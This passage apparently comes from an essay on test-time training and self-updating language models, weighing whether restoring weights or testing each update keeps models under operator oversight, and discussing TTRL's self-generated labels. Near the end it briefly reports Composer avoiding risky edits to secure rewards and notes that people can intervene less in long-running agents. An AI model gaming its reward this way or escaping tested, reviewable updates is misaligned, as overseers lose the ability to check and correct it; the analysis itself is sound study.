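The boundary arguably survives wherever an operator restores the weights or tests each update. The operator can then identify a known version of the model, return to it after a failure, and take responsibility for it. The FDA's plans and OpenAI's review both depend on this idea.

Restoring the original weights after an answer is weaker support for a boundary between acting and training than testing is. The model that gives the answer isn't the one developers tested, and it may exist for only a few minutes. To investigate a harmful answer, the operator would need to save the temporary weights or reproduce the training exactly. Developers could test the whole procedure in advance by letting the model adapt to many sample questions and evaluating its answers. That would show how the procedure usually performs, but not how it would handle an unusual question.

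Others could argue that the boundary has become a matter of degree. Niu and colleagues observe that the line between learning and extra computation at test time is "not strict". Systems also differ in how many weights they change (ELM trains only small memories, while Cursor updates every weight), how long the changes last and how many people they affect.

Speed and size describe the range of systems well, but they can be misleading measures of risk. A more useful measure is the number of answers an update can affect before anyone tests it. That number is one if the model resets after each question, zero under Cursor's procedure, which updates often but tests each update before release, and unlimited for a service that updates continually without such a test. By this measure, testing before release matters more than the time between updates.

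A more radical position is that the boundary should be removed. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict a generation of agents that will learn mainly from experience, rather than from human data as today's models do, and gain superhuman abilities. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay, summarises their proposal as agents that act in the world, observe the results and improve throughout their lifetimes. On this view, a system that only reproduces human knowledge can't reliably discover anything beyond it.

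A frozen model's knowledge goes out of date. *ALAS* (2025), a paper on models that update their own knowledge, points out that models released in mid-2024 can't reliably answer questions about events later that year. A system can look up recent documents and add them to the prompt, but this doesn't update the model itself.

Zuo and colleagues cite Silver and Sutton's proposal partly to motivate TTRL, which they say lets a model "generate its own experiences". But a majority vote provides much narrower experience. A model that has never encountered any information about an event can't learn what happened from 64 of its own guesses. Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as an exam result or a change in someone's heart rate. TTT-Discover's measured running times and Cursor's user reactions are closer to such rewards than agreement among a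 model's own answers is.

They also acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. Composer's habit of avoiding risky edits showed that rewards from the world wouldn't remove that problem. Their argument is a strong reason to let learning continue during use, but it depends on rewards that can reveal the agent's mistakes. A model that supplies its own labels loses that protection, whether it trains before or after release.
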